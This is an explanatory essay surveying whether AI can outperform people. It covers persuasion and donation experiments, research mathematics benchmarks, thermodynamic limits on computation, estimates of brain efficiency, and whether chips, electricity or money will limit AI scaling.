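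The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and they communicated only in text, so a friend, or a salesman in the same room, might do better than these canvassers did. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

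### Is giving to charity against your interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest, and changing an opinion about policy does not require that. The fourth experiment came closer by using real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

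Narayanan and Kapoor had already commented on a similar test, which measured whether AI models could talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. A donor loses money but may get something they want more, such as the knowledge that they have helped a child. A pound is also too little for most people to think hard about. Someone who can be persuaded to give a pound to a good cause won't necessarily reveal a password or send their savings to a swindler.

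This is a fair objection, and it means that the second prediction remains mostly untested. Testing it is hard because no ethics committee would let researchers try to ruin their participants. Success at fundraising should still make us somewhat less confident in the prediction. Fraudsters use some of the same methods as fundraisers, including factual claims that the listener can't check, and people sometimes fall for them. If an AI system can make many more such claims in a conversation than a person can, this would probably help it commit fraud as well as raise money for good causes.

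### Why mathematics was different

There turned out to be a lot of room to do better in research mathematics. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems for testing AI systems. The best system at the time solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means the problems are now too easy to show which of the best systems is better.

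Mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so a system with a perfect score would not exceed what mathematicians as a group can do. It would probably exceed any one of them, because few people could solve research problems in so many fields. Open problems are a better test of whether AI systems can surpass the whole profession. The forecaster at Telling the Future used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but gave up that view once the models began to solve important open problems.

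A mathematical statement is either true or false, so its "chance" q is 1 or 0, the irreducible error q × (1 − q) is zero, and every mistake comes from the reasoner. To leave room for improvement, people must also be far from the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no irreducible error either, but people already play it perfectly. In mathematics there is room to do better, because some problems have defeated mathematicians for a century.

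Mathematics also makes it easy to learn from attempts. A computer can often check a proof or a numerical answer immediately, so a developer can let a model try thousands of times and train it on the attempts that worked. A forecaster has to wait months for an outcome, and even then a bad forecast may score well. Some companies avoid this wait by giving their systems only old information and asking them to "predict" events that have already happened. Quick checking explains why AI systems improved so fast in mathematics, but it doesn't determine how much room there is to do better than people. Alexander makes a similar distinction when he uses chess to estimate the ceiling for forecasting. A task can be hard to train for and still leave plenty of room above the best people.

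Persuasion doesn't fit neatly with either. Its outcome depends on another person's mind, which nobody can fully observe, so there must be a lot of irreducible error. Yet AI systems did better than world-champion debaters, because the debaters were limited by how fast they could write. A noisy task can leave plenty of room to do better than people if they have a weakness that the noise doesn't hide, and we may not discover that weakness until a system without it attempts the task.

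AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's broader position, including the thesis that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. But Alexander, one of its co-authors, has also suggested that if AI forecasters level off near the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least for the near future. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that this gives them too much credit, even if forecasting has a high irreducible error. The mathematics results support that criticism. AI systems went from 5% to nearly 100% on Tier 4 while only drawing level with individual superforecasters, so a ceiling in one task is weak evidence of a ceiling in another.

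Narayanan and Kapoor said only that relatively few tasks leave much room to do better than skilled people, and they could count mathematics among them. But many jobs contain both kinds of task. A lawyer may have to find every clause in a thousand contracts that conflicts with a new law. This task has a definite answer, and people miss some of the clauses because they read slowly and their attention drifts. The same lawyer may also have to predict what a particular jury will decide, and even a great deal more reading may not improve that forecast much.

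## How far are brains and computers from the limits set by physics?

Even when a task leaves plenty of room to do better than people, an AI system can outperform them only if it has the resources for the computation required. Computation takes energy in both brains and chips, and physics sets a minimum energy for some operations. If brains were close to that minimum, no machine could think using much less energy than a person does.

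### The least energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a program resets it to 0 without checking what was there. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same one, so some trace of the old value must survive. If that trace isn't elsewhere in the computer, it has gone into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

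The amount of heat follows from the definition of entropy. A system that could be in any of W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell cuts its possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature T this takes kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, that is

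1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, one joule, which a one-watt device uses in a second, could erase about 3 × 10^20 bits.

AI developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that each FLOP erases about ten bits. An operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and returns one, which erases eight bits, and they allow a little extra for intermediate steps. At that rate, one joule could power about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Chips in early 2025 performed roughly 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer.

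Ordinary chips can't close the whole gap, because they also have to be reliable. An energy barrier separates a stored 0 from a stored 1, and if its height is E, the chance that heat pushes the bit across at any given moment is roughly exp(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10^20 opportunities for error every second. Keeping this to one error a second takes a barrier of about 46 kT, or 67 times the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise estimates that reliability raises the energy needed by one or two orders of magnitude. If a chip loses 46 kT every time it switches, the gap shrinks from 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 5.

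Wires are a bigger obstacle. A chip sends a signal by charging a wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed as transistors have shrunk. At 0.65 volts, charging that centimetre takes about 0.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), nearly 150 million times the Landauer limit. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, while the arithmetic takes 0.15. They estimate that the present type of chip could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule with four-bit numbers, some 200 times better than the chips of 2023, though they were aiming only for the right order of magnitude.

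### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't always have to erase. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because you can work out the input from the output. AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the operation loses information.

A slightly larger operation avoids the loss. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are left unchanged, so no information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could do any computation with reversible steps like this. It can copy out the answer, then run the steps backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Lloyd compares the energy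 to a loan from a battery, which the computer returns after each operation.

A real reversible computer would still make errors, and removing each one dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Reversible circuits also tend to be slower, larger and more sensitive to noise. Engineers have built small ones that waste less energy than conventional circuits, but nobody has built a competitive AI chip this way. Because reversible computing is possible in principle, the Landauer limit isn't a final ceiling on efficiency, though it may be one in practice.

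Even a computer that wasted no energy would have a maximum speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E takes at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. Lloyd applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs a kilogram and turns all its mass into energy, and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off, even if it made only one error in ten billion operations. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, he estimates 10^40 operations a second. The limit applies to reversible computers too, but it is far too high to keep any machine near the human level.

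### The brain on the same scale

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026). To compare it with a chip, we also need to know how much computation it does, which is much harder to estimate because neurons don't perform floating-point operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked instead how many FLOP a second would be enough for a computer with the right software to do what a brain does.

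His main estimate starts with synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and on average each receives a signal, or spike, between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses every second. One FLOP might capture the effect of each spike, while 100 would leave room for more complicated effects and for learning. Multiplying gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, and Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. At that figure the brain's efficiency is

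10^15 FLOP a second ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

| | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if 10^13 FLOP a second are enough | 5 × 10^11 |
| Chips in early 2025 | about 10^13 |
| Brain, if it takes 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Ceiling for the present type of chip | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Brain, if it takes 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer limit, at ten erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 |

With the middle figure, the brain is five times as efficient as the chips. With the highest figure it is 500 times as efficient, and with the lowest the chips are 20 times as efficient as the brain, so we can't say which is more efficient today.

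The true figure could also lie outside the range. Carlsmith notes that a computer might have to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, which would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP a second even at one FLOP per update. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 FLOP a second is more than enough. Chiel and colleagues concede that we may not know the brain's efficiency exactly until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP.

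The Landauer limit gives a rough upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, or 7 × 10^20 FLOP a second if each FLOP takes ten erasures. This assumes that the brain erases information as ordinary computers do. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as airtight, but he gives a less than 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP a second.

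The uncertainty matters less for electricity bills than the table suggests. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, a computer doing 10^15 FLOP a second draws 100 watts. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP a second, it would draw 10 kilowatts, which costs about a dollar an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The computer would also need enough fast memory and, above all, software that makes its operations as useful as the brain's, and nobody knows how to write that software.

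### Is the brain as good as a brain can be?

Biologists have found signs that neurons are near a limit of their own. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes work on noise in nerve cells by Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge. A neuron produces its signals with ion channels, tiny valves that let charged atoms through its membrane. These valves are so small that heat alone can open them. Stiffer valves would misfire less but take more energy to open, so neurons use large numbers of loose valves and respond to what most of them do.

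Axons, the fibres that carry neurons' signals, have fewer ion channels when they are thin, so random channel openings are more likely to set off accidental signals. The brain's thinnest axons probably send about six accidental signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to use at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster.

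Brains also need a lot of energy from food. A person's brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and a newborn's brain uses 65%. Dettmers, who argues that artificial general intelligence won't happen, also cites this energy use as a sign that brains are near a limit. A larger brain needs longer connections too, so wiring takes up a larger share of its volume and leaves less for the cells that do the computing. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from further growth rather than a hard stop.

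Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, makes the broader claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where no design can improve in one respect, such as energy, without getting worse in another, such as size or speed. He was answering Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

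Cannell assumes that the brain carries out 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules per operation. An improvement of six orders of magnitude would reduce this to 10^−19 joules, about the energy needed to store a single bit reliably, and he argues that a synapse does more than a single bit's worth of work. If he is right, only a reversible computer could achieve Yudkowsky's factor, and it would have to be larger, slower or more sensitive to noise.

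Cannell's arithmetic is sound if we accept his figure for what a synapse does, but it still allows an improvement of three or four orders of magnitude. He accepts that the brain is far from the ultimate thermodynamic limits, and says he isn't claiming that it is perfectly optimised for intelligence. He was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI system could improve itself a millionfold within days. Over decades, different materials could move the frontier itself. Engineers can replace a component that has reached its limit, while evolution has to keep using membranes and ion channels.

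Efficiency also depends on the job. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, observed in 2018 that a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess better than any person. Byrnes estimates that a network of under 50 million weights is enough, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would beat people at science. Cannell replies that chess and Go are so simple that most of a large brain is wasted on them. Christiano and Cannell could both be right, because evolution may have made the brain very good at keeping a person alive but inefficient at any particular modern task. Byrnes suspects, however, that dropping irrelevant jobs such as smell would save only about a factor of two.

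### Size as a substitute for efficiency

A person can't think harder by eating for two. A computer can use more power whenever its owner adds more chips, so its total computation can grow even if its efficiency never improves:

computation per second = power × FLOP per joule

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 first in September, at about 946 megawatts, which is as much power as 47 million brains use. If all of it went into chips that achieved 10^13 FLOP per joule, the centre could carry out about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP a second. That would equal the computation of 9.5 million brains at Carlsmith's middle figure. At the top of his range, brains would be 500 times as efficient as the chips, but the centre would still match the computation of 95,000 of them. Whether it could do the same thinking as that many people depends on the software.

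Larger computers have longer signal delays. At the H100's clock speed, light travels only 16 centimetres in a cycle, so distant parts of a machine have to work without waiting for each other. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, explains that spreading a computer out makes it easier to cool but slower to coordinate. As an extreme case, he calculates that a solid diamond computer could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's, before its own gravity crushed it. A light signal would take 65 milliseconds to cross it. Such a machine could run an enormous number of copies of a program side by side, but it couldn't carry out one chain of dependent steps any faster than a small computer could.

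### Adding up the room for improvement

Davidson and colleagues try to estimate how far AI could progress before physics stopped it. They use effective compute, which counts doubling software efficiency as equal to doubling the hardware. They describe their work as a rough research note, and they leave out regulation, human delays and everything else that might stop progress sooner.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | How far the estimate goes |
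|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | better training than a human brain receives |
| Chip technology | 2 or 6 | the best of the present type of chip, or the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | 5 or 14 | solar power on Earth, or all the Sun's energy |

The total comes to 24 orders of magnitude with Earth-based energy and 33 with the Sun's entire output.

The figure for production on Earth starts with the share of the world's electricity that AI chips use, estimated at 0.1 to 0.3%. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times as much would be more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, so the figure is a physical limit rather than a practical plan.

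Software is the largest item in the table and the weakest estimate. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, which is about 30 years at 10^15 FLOP a second. They put GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 will be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software would have at least 5 orders of magnitude to gain before it learned as efficiently as a person. They add 4 to 12 orders for improving on the brain itself, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13.

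The figure of 5 orders of magnitude depends on a guess about a model that didn't yet exist. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the name doesn't confirm the guess. If the training took 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be 3 orders instead of 5. The estimate for a human lifetime is as uncertain as Carlsmith's range, so it could be off by 2 orders either way. The other 4 to 12 orders come from work that Davidson had not yet published, and the ends of that range differ by a factor of 100 million.

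No law like Landauer's sets the minimum number of operations a mind needs, so the software estimate isn't a physical limit. Experts disagree enormously about it. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, too little for what a person knows, but he gives 75% odds that one gaming PC from 2023 would be enough. Cannell thinks a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, since evolution and human researchers have both arrived at neural networks. Gains that large do occur on particular problems. For example, pruning lets a chess program look twelve moves ahead in seconds instead of a century, a speedup of almost 9 orders of magnitude, but we can't infer from this that general reasoning has a shortcut of that size.

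Physics leaves room to multiply today's computation by ten million, even without the software estimate or any new type of chip. Chip technology accounts for 2 orders of magnitude of this and production for 5. Much of this is far beyond what anyone could build soon, and the supply of chips, power and money may stop growth much earlier.

### Would a superintelligence need more power than a country has?

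Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, came to the opposite conclusion. They argue that a superintelligence on present types of chip would need far more energy than any industrial country can supply. Their equation is

power needed = power of a brain × f × G × s

Here f is how many times more efficient a brain is than a computer, G is the number of people the system has to outperform, and s is the margin by which it must do so. The paper assumes a brain uses 12 watts and sets s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f = 2.7 × 10^13, outperforming one person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Outperforming all eight billion people together would take 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output.

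The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, so a human brain's 10^11 neurons would draw 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, and Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 30,000 too. They seem to have made an error, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is about 2 × 10^8 and they use 9 × 10^8, but a factor of four hardly matters here.

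Stiefel and Coggan hold that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. They therefore assume that a machine needs close to the full amount of computation required to simulate neurons. Davidson and colleagues instead count only the computation needed to do what the brain achieves.

Simulating a human brain in real time with the Blue Brain method would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP a second, over 400 million times Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain's computation. At Carlsmith's figure, chips from early 2025 would need 100 watts to match the brain. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate is 3 × 10^14 watts, 12.5 orders of magnitude more. Nearly 9 of those orders come from simulating neurons, a little over 3 from Blue Brain's less efficient computer, and the rest from the slip.

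Byrnes explains why simulation is a misleading measure. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes vastly more work. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate it perfectly, while imitations that were good enough to play had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

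Brains would also do very badly on this test, which makes one kind of machine imitate the other's parts. A person with pencil and paper might manage one simple operation a second on 20 watts, or 0.05 FLOP per joule. By that measure, a chip is 200 trillion times as efficient as a brain.

Nobody has proved that the fine detail of neurons isn't essential to human intelligence, but Stiefel and Coggan would need evidence to argue that it is. AI systems have already matched or passed skilled people at chess, persuasion and research mathematics without simulating ion channels. Stiefel and Coggan set these successes aside because they come from limited domains. That may be reasonable when judging whether a machine has a mind like ours, but it doesn't help determine what the machine can achieve.

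Their equation is still useful with different numbers. If a brain's worth of computation takes 100 watts, outperforming one person by a factor of three takes 300 watts. Outperforming all eight billion people by the same factor takes 2.4 terawatts, twice the generating capacity of the United States, crudely assuming that the computation of separate brains can be added together. Ho and colleagues consider a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency possible for the present type of chip, which would reduce the requirement to 12 gigawatts, or about 13 data centres the size of Colossus 2.

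## Will chips, power or money run out first?

Physics allows far more computation than anyone does today, but companies have to make the chips, find electricity for them and pay for both. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that these practical limits are close. He wrote in December 2025 that scaling (improving AI by training larger models with more data and computation) had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

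### Why Dettmers expects scaling to stop

A chip has to bring numbers together before it can multiply them, and Dettmers says the resources needed to do this grow with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's caches, which store data on the chip, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have farther to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but improve data movement less, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP a second, but it would be useless because no memory could supply numbers fast enough.

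Dettmers thinks the design of language models is nearly optimal for the same reason. Most of them are transformers, networks that alternate between two operations. One processes the information at each token separately, and the other, called attention, gathers information from elsewhere in the text. He considers this close to the most efficient possible mix of processing information locally and moving it over long distances, so he expects little improvement from new designs.

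For decades, the number of transistors a given sum could buy doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that this growth has either stalled or is approaching physical limits, depending on the measure. Dettmers says that the performance of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, peaked relative to their price around 2018. He argues that they have since improved only through features that designers can add only once, such as circuits specialised for the multiplications in neural networks, faster memory beside the processor, and numbers stored in fewer bits.

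Shorter numbers are one such feature, and the gains from them eventually run out. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do roughly twice as many operations and has half as much data to move. Switching from 8 bits to 4 doubles the speed again. After that, only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Dettmers's research on number formats convinced him that manufacturers have already adopted the best ones, and that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

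Dettmers's last premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. If each equal improvement takes ten times as much computation as the one before, the fifth takes 10,000 times as much as the first. He thinks research has the same problem because most ideas in a field are variations on earlier ones. In particle physics, for example, experiments now cost billions of dollars and have mostly ruled theories out. While GPUs were improving exponentially, AI companies could make steady progress without a steep rise in costs. He argues that once GPUs stop improving, costs have to grow exponentially, which soon becomes physically impossible.

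### Are AI chips still getting better?

Epoch AI compared the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter with what buyers paid for them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation. The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. The growth therefore isn't just the result of using shorter numbers, a source of gains that Dettmers says is used up.

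Some of the gain in performance per dollar comes from changes in which chips companies bought. Epoch counts Google's chips at what they cost Google, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, so buying more Google chips raises the average performance per dollar. But comparing two Nvidia chips gives a similar result. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on the GB300 bought 2.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the H100 in early 2023.

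Tests on real work count against one reply Dettmers could make, that these speeds come from specification sheets and his point was about memory failing to keep up with them. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the GB300 with its predecessor on a large open model. On paper, the newer chip was 1.5 times as fast and cost 1.2 times as much to run, so it should have done 1.25 times as much work per dollar. The best measured result was 2.31 times, because the extra memory allowed a more efficient way of dividing the model among the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the capacity to run agents, which takes memory and communication between chips into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

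GPUs therefore did not stop improving around 2018. However, Dettmers did expect further gains from better memory and from arranging many chips in a rack, and thought the rack-level gains would run out in 2026 or 2027. The GB300's improvement is of this kind, so he may still be right about what happens next.

### How much computing power goes to waste?

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. Together AI rents out computing power for AI, so it benefits from optimism about AI. Its *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's argument that leading training runs often used only about 20% of the FLOP their chips could perform, and that running a finished model often used less than 10%. Fu added that companies had trained the models of the day on old hardware, so those models did not yet show the effect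 of the newest chips. Fu and Dettmers debated the question the next month in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

Low utilisation can result from the memory problem that worries Dettmers. The chip in the earlier example can read a model's 100 gigabytes of weights 50 times a second. If each weight takes up one byte, the model has 100 billion weights. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 200 billion FLOP, so the chip does 10^13 FLOP a second in a single conversation. If it is capable of 2 × 10^15, it is using 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity and spending the rest of its time waiting for memory. It can raise utilisation to 20% by using each reading of the weights to write a token in each of 40 conversations, but this requires enough users and enough memory to keep track of all their conversations.

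Better software can recover some of the waste. DataCentreNews UK reports Nvidia's claim that, within four months, software updates made its GB200 systems up to five times better at producing quick replies. This is the manufacturer's own best-case figure, but the gain required no new hardware.

Even perfect software would delay a shortage of chips, power or money only briefly. Raising utilisation in training from 20% to 100% would increase useful computation fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, so Fu's headroom in training equals about one year of growth at that pace.

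### Progress since the forecast

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, giving more weight to harder benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI, a score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Companies can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

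| Model with the highest score | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and the others from its table of leading models. The best score rose by about 11 points in the nine months after Dettmers's essay, or 15 points a year. The average since September 2024 was 14 points a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown. Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Some of this apparent sudden jump may come from a change Epoch made to its statistical method that month. Globaia's chart now shows GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126.

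Dettmers had also suggested on Twitter that there might be no meaningful improvement after Google's Gemini. If he meant Gemini 3 Pro, the newest version at the time, that suggestion has held up badly. But his forecast of one or two more years of scaling extends to December 2027, so progress until then is consistent with it. Fu's point about old hardware adds a delay, because models trained on existing chips would keep arriving for a while even if chips stopped improving. The index would therefore have to keep climbing at its present rate well into 2028 to refute the forecast.

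A steady climb even fits the premise that linear progress needs exponential resources, because training computation was growing exponentially at the same time. But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year multiply the horizon by

2^(14/5) ≈ 7

every year. The same models therefore show linear progress on one measure and exponential progress on another. Dettmers's premise needs a unit of progress before anyone can test it.

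The index also rose for reasons other than extra hardware. Its best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Models without this training gained only 6 points a year. Dettmers might call reasoning another feature that developers can add only once. According to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. It saw no clear bottleneck in computation, data or algorithms over the following 12 months, but warned that it might have missed some. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these findings.

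Dettmers himself soon gave an example of software progress that needed little hardware. In his January 2026 post on coding agents, he described a team of five researchers who began with 32 GPUs. They picked random functions in working code and told a model that there was a bug nearby. There usually wasn't one, but the model found something to tidy up, and the team used the record of its work as training data. With a couple of GPU-days of training on a company's own code, a model with 32 billion weights could match or beat the model that had generated its training data. In the same post, he repeated that research on shorter numbers was reaching diminishing returns. The two statements are consistent, since he had warned in his essay that software innovations could make expensive hardware a liability.

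### What is scarce now, and what must slow first

The current shortage is of working chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and in November Epoch wrote that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, is also scarce, and only a few companies make it.

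Supply is growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. Dettmers is therefore right that growth at this rate requires exponentially rising spending. His claim that costs used to grow roughly linearly is less convincing, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that the cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine.

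Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI describes one in New Carlisle, built for Anthropic by Amazon, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost about $1 billion. If the investment lasts five years, the capital costs $7 billion a year. The owner could pay several times the usual price for electricity without changing the total much. Getting a gigawatt to one place is harder, because new power stations and grid connections can take years to build. So far this hasn't stopped the leading companies. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch.

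AI chips used about 0.2% of the world's electricity in early 2025, taking the middle of Davidson and colleagues' range. After nine doublings, they would use all of it. If consumption doubled every year, growth would have to slow before 2034 unless the world generated far more electricity.

Money would force a slowdown sooner. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and that its spending grows fourfold annually. Three more years of such growth would bring it to

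$40 billion × 4³ ≈ $2.6 trillion

a year, roughly the annual output of Italy. A single company can't spend that much unless its revenue becomes larger than any company's has ever been. OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year, which only delays the problem slightly.

The slowdown could come much earlier if investors lose confidence. Fortune (2026) reports that customers increasingly treat tokens as a commodity, like salt or wheat. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable if token prices fall. Companies issued these bonds to build data centres before they had tenants. Cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, add to the pressure on prices. Epoch found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. Customers willing to wait that long may not pay a large premium for the newest model.

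Chips are the tightest limit now, but at current growth rates, spending will have to slow before the world runs short of electricity. Local power shortages could still delay individual data centres.

### Falling prices and rising costs

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped fast. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Epoch estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

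At the frontier, costs have risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled historical prices for running benchmarks and found that much of the recent progress required more expensive models. They warn that benchmark records may therefore misrepresent what a dollar can buy.

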